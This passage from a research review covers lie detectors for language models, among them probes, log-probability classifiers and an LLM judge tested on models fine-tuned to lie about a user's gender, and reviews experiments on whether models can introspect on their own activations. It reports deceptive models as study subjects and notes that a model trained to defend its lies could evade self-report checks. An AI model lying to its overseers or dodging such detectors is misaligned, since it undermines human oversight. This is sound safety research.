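The threshold is part of the problem, as it was for the logic questions in the previous section. The instruction-pair probe's AUROC of 0.75 is well above chance, but the threshold taken from ordinary conversations is wrong for these questions. The follow-up probe has the same median AUROC, so its higher balanced accuracy may come from a better threshold rather than a better signal.

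To find out whether training caused the failures, the researchers gave an untrained Qwen 3.5 27B the system prompts for the gender models. The instruction-pair probe and the log-probability classifier stayed at chance (0.50 and 0.51), so they can't detect this kind of lie even when it comes from a prompt. The follow-up probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training caused its weaker result on the trained gender models.

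### Written reasoning against internal evidence

The judge did best on the trained models too, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had kept only the lies whose reasoning revealed the belief, and the judge reads that reasoning. They therefore excluded any lie where the model represented the user's gender without writing it down. This selection favours the judge, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the judge would do when a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal its belief.

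This difficulty is partly unavoidable. Anyone who labels a statement as a lie must already have some evidence that the model believes otherwise, and detectors that rely on similar evidence will do better on the test. A fairer comparison would select lies using the model's behaviour in other tasks, such as the French verb endings, regardless of what its reasoning contains. The researchers could then run the judge with and without the reasoning. If the probes still found lies that the judge missed, the activations would contain information that the text doesn't reveal.

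How accurate a detector needs to be depends on its purpose. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors can contribute to an audit alongside other evidence, from a strong hope, that they can support claims such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model doesn't believe it has a certain goal". They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one well out of reach. Their tests support this view. Even on prompted lies, the best single-layer probe for GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models they tested, reached only 0.91.

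Text-based detection doesn't always need a separate judge. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked models, including some fine-tuned to lie, to classify their own statements as truthful or not, and obtained an average AUROC of 0.82. Their best technique used a model fine-tuned for honesty as the classifier and reached 0.88. The lying models had not learned to defend their lies when classifying them, so a model trained to do so might be much harder to catch by asking.

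## Asking a model to report its own internal states

Asking a model whether it has just lied is one way of prompting it about itself. A researcher can also ask what it knows, why it gave an answer, or how confident it is, as in P(True). The replies are easy to collect, but they are ordinary output. People often describe their thoughts in writing, so a model can learn to write similar descriptions without access to its own activations.

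### When a report is evidence

A model's report is evidence about an internal state only if it depends on that state and predicts it better than an outside observer could from the text. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that a model that correctly calls itself a Transformer may only have learned this sentence in training. The model must also not base its report on its own earlier output. If steering makes a model write three sentences about oceans, both the model and any reader can infer from them that something is wrong.

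Suppose a model processes "The keys to the cabinet" and then reports that it gave "are" a higher probability than "is" as the next word. Anyone who speaks English could have guessed this. The model's reports would be more informative if it sometimes gave the wrong verb a higher probability and reported doing so for exactly those sentences.

An observer with the model's parameters and enough computing power could work out its activations from the text. The comparison therefore has to be with a more limited observer, such as another language model or a classifier trained on the text.

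### A model compared with its near copies

Song and colleagues used other models as the observers. For each pair of models A and B, they correlated A's prompted grammaticality preferences with B's string probabilities. If A's answers draw on its own probabilities, they should correlate more strongly with those probabilities than with the probabilities of a nearly identical model B.

On the 294 minimal pairs where the models differed most, model A's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a copy trained from a different random start. They predicted the probabilities of other models in the same family about as well. The correlation was significantly lower only for unrelated models, by 0.03. Even within a single model, it never exceeded 0.25.

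In a second experiment, models had to choose which of two words better continues a text. Some texts were nonsense sentences or random word sequences. These have no correct continuation, so a model's answers and probabilities can't agree just because both are right. Again, the models had no advantage in predicting themselves.

Copies that differ only in their random start are a strict comparison, but their probabilities are so similar that any advantage from A and B being the same model would be small. The less similar pairs are therefore important. Song and colleagues used a regression to account for how similar two models' probabilities were, and still found no extra benefit when A and B were the same model. They acknowledge that larger, closed models might behave differently.

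Fine-tuning may change the result. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour, for example the second character of their answer to a given prompt. They predicted it better than other models trained on the same facts about that behaviour. Song and colleagues object that this comparison did not control for how similar the models were. The advantage disappeared when models had to predict whether a user's hints would sway their answers, and the models failed to predict several properties of their long responses.

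### Labels computed from activations

In another test, a model predicts labels that researchers computed from its activations. In a 2025 experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, a probe scored a model's activations on sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and the researchers divided the scores into two classes, which they used as labels. The model then saw sentences with their labels and had to label new ones. It did better than chance, which the researchers took as a sign that it could monitor its activations.

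Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspected that the model was only classifying the sentences. The original probe separated ethical from unethical actions, which a model can do without monitoring its own activations. They trained a new probe on shuffled labels, so that its direction no longer tracked ethics, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common class. However, a model with access to its activations might still fail this test, because a few hundred examples may not be enough for it to pick out an arbitrary direction.

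Singh and colleagues' other control, from a related study, does not have this weakness. The labels in that study recorded, at three levels, how strongly a model's activations favoured a fact from training over a contradictory claim in the prompt. The researchers gave a linear probe only the initial word vectors of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". It predicted the labels with 50% accuracy for Llama 3 70B and 57% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 46% and 48% for the models' own reports. Even without the later activations, the probe did at least as well as the models' reports.

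### Inserting a concept into the activations

Lindsey's experiments at Anthropic, first released in October 2025, avoid this problem because the text is the same whether or not the state is present. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded the activation just before a model's answer to "Tell me about [word]" and subtracted the average for other words to get a vector for that word. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, and added the word's vector to the activations while asking whether the model detected one and what it was about.

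To count as a success, an answer had to be coherent, report an injection before mentioning the word, and then name the concept. In one failure, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, used the word "amphitheaters" for no reason, and only then changed its answer, so it could have inferred the injection from its own text.

With the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Models that had not been trained as assistants gave so many false alarms that they did no better than chance overall.

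Lindsey tested two simpler explanations. The first was that the vectors might make the model say "yes" to anything, but they did not increase the number of "yes" answers to unrelated questions. The second was that a vector for "poetry" might make the model tend to mention poetry, and saying "yes" was the easiest way to bring it up. To test this, Lindsey changed the prompt so that the model could talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still reported injections in 18% of 50 trials.

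The report therefore depends on the activations, at least sometimes, but only in detecting and naming the concept. Opus 4.1 also described injected thoughts as feeling "artificially placed", and the experiment can't confirm such details. The model did much worse when the prompt didn't explain the set-up and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. Its answers then suggested introspection in 2 of 50 trials.

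### Detecting an anomaly without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. Excluding incoherent answers, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of trials, depending on the layer, and Llama 3.1 405B in up to 31.7%. Neither model reported an injection in any of its 30 or 50 control trials. But Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9% of trials, and Llama in at most 12.9%.

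Of the 4,733 wrong concepts that Qwen named, 75% were "apple", whatever the researchers had injected. If the models could partly read the injected concept, their mistakes should resemble it. Correct names also came later in the answer than wrong ones, after about 43 words compared with about 12 at one layer. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the answer began, Qwen still reported an injection about as often, but it mentioned the concept far less when the injection was in the later layers. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, and that the correct name mostly results from steering, which makes the word more likely.

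Some of the "yes" answers did not come from detecting the injection. At one setting, the injection made Qwen say "yes" in 29% of coherent answers when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than for the real question, so a bias towards "yes" explains only part of the effect at this setting. At many other layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself.

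A model's answer can also leave out information that is present in its middle layers. Lederman and Mahowald applied the output weights to activations from those layers, a method called the logit lens. Even when the model went on to deny an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than it was without an injection, but it fell again in the late layers. The prompt also affects accuracy. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), adding a document about introspection to the prompt lowered Llama-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, although a similar document helped Qwen-32B.

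Singh and colleagues tested whether models can tell an injection from an unusual prompt. They added a condition with no injection, where the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they often classified these prompts as injections too. Adding "manipulated text" as an option did not help. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention".

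Llama's errors fit the idea that it detects anomalies in general. Qwen's are harder to interpret, because a model that mostly reports no intervention may just be handling the three options badly. Either way, the reports in Lindsey's design still depend on internal states, since the text was identical in both conditions. But the evidence doesn't support the claim that the models represent those states as their own, because, as Singh and colleagues point out, a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation is unusually large could also pass the test.

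Training can make models much better at detecting steering. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) checked its measurements on a model trained to report steering. The model's sensitivity was d′ = 5.15 on directions it had not been trained on, equivalent to 99.5% detection with 0.5% false alarms. But such training may give a model a mechanism for this one task, so the result is weak evidence of what untrained models can do.

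### What makes a representation verbalisable

Models may be able to report only some of their internal states. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) proposes an account of which ones, based on Anthropic's Claude models. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes available for speech and reasoning when it enters a workspace that many parts of the brain can access.

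They call a representation verbalisable if it tends to make the model say the corresponding word, now or later, across many contexts. To measure this, they change an activation h at layer l and position t very slightly, and calculate the effect on the final layer at the same and later positions t′. Averaging over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix for each layer:

J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t

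If u_are again stands for the model's output weights for "are", the token's score at an earlier layer is roughly

u_are · (J_l h) = v_are · h

so every token has its own direction v in each layer. Gurnee and colleagues call this the Jacobian lens. Like a linear probe, it computes weighted sums of the activation, but it needs no labels.

A representation of spiders makes "8" more likely in a question about how many legs a spider has. But its average effect across many prompts should mostly be to make "spider" more likely, so the lens labels it with that word.

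In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When the researchers swapped the activation's coordinates along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions, the model answered "Rugby".

This is partly true by construction, because the directions are derived from their effect on output tokens. For a fairer test, the researchers computed concept vectors as in Lindsey's experiments and approximated each one with a combination of 16 lens directions, which captured only 6–7% of its variance. Swapping this verbalisable part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder, scaled to the same size.

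Even information that a model uses need not be verbalisable. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage whose lines all had about the same length. The researchers changed any count in the forties to one in the sixties along the lens directions:

| Task | Numbers in the lens? | Normal output | Output after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | no | line breaks in the right place | the same |
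| Give the length of a line | yes | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | yes | F | S |

The model needs the line length for all three tasks, but the number appeared in the lens only when the question required it. The results were similar across 11 passages.

This may be one reason a probe can decode information that never appears in a model's answers. A probe can use any direction that predicts its label, including the many that hardly affect the model's reports. For example, a model may use the grammatical number of "keys" to choose "are" without having any representation that would make it say "plural" when asked.

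In the line-length experiment, asking for the information was enough to make it verbalisable. The explanation therefore accounts better for why a model leaves information out of answers to other questions than for why it answers a direct question wrongly. To apply it to the Volvo B58, for instance, researchers would have to show that "Volvo" can be decoded outside the verbalisable part but is missing from that part.

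The lens can also miss concepts, because it covers only those that are single tokens and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network. When swapping small numbers failed in another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues noted that the model might represent numbers along directions other than those of the number words. The same could be true of the line lengths, in which case they could be in the workspace without appearing in the lens's output.

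### Training a language model to read activations

Instead of asking the model itself, researchers can give its activations to a second language model, called a decoder, and ask the decoder about them. *LatentQA* (2024) and *Activation Oracles* (2025) both take this approach. The training works as follows:

1. The original model processes a text, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate followed by a user's question, and the researcher records some activations.
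2. The researcher pairs these with a question and its correct answer, such as "How will the model speak?" and "Like a pirate."
3. The decoder, usually a copy of the original model, gets the question together with the recorded activations, which the researcher inserts into its own.
4. Training adjusts the decoder's parameters to make the correct answer more probable.

The result is a probe that accepts questions in ordinary language, including ones nobody wrote a label for. *Activation Oracles* uses a wider range of training tasks and tests the decoder on models fine-tuned to have information that the text doesn't state, such as a secret word.

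A decoder is also far more powerful than any MLP probe, and it has learned facts of its own. Suppose the activations come from a text about France, and the decoder correctly names Paris as the capital. The decoder may have extracted only "France" from the activations and supplied "Paris" itself, in which case the answer isn't evidence that the original model represents the capital.

Two controls can test whether a decoder's answer depends on the activations it receives. The researcher can train a second decoder in the same way but give it the text instead of the activations. If it does equally well, the activations added nothing that a reader couldn't infer from the text. The researcher can also give the original decoder activations from an unrelated text and ask the same question. If the answer stays the same, it comes from the question and the decoder's general knowledge.

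The most convincing tests use information that the decoder can't already have. Researchers can fine-tune the original model on a randomly chosen secret word and leave the decoder unchanged. If the decoder names the word, and a decoder given only the text can't, the word must have come from the activations. Researchers can also use the original model's mistakes. If the original model represents Sydney as the capital of Australia, a faithful decoder should answer "Sydney", even though it would otherwise answer "Canberra".

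A decoder that passes these tests still shows only that the information is decodable, not that the original model uses it.

### Reading the effect of a question

Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, combine a prompt with a probe in a different way. They interrupt a model while it solves a mathematics problem and have it write a question to a "teacher", usually another copy of itself. Before the teacher replies, an MLP probe uses the final-layer activations from before and after the question to predict how often the model will reach the correct answer.

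Using both activations worked better than using either alone. The probe's Brier score, the average squared error of its predicted probabilities, ranged from 0.157 for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.121 for Qwen3-14B. Lower is better, but these scores should be compared with a baseline. If a model solves 85% of the problems, predicting 0.85 every time gives a score of 0.13 for single answers.

Luo and colleagues then let the model ask its question and revise its solution whenever the probe predicted trouble and a separate scoring model also rated the reasoning as weak. Of the solutions selected this way, 51.4% had been wrong, and the revisions raised accuracy on the selected solutions by only 0.22 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 19.3 points in cases where all five original attempts had been wrong, but fell by 13.8 points in the far more common cases where all five had been right.

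The signal in the activations is therefore not enough for the model to correct itself. The same information may also be available from the text. The study doesn't test whether a classifier that reads the question and the unfinished solution could predict failure just as well.
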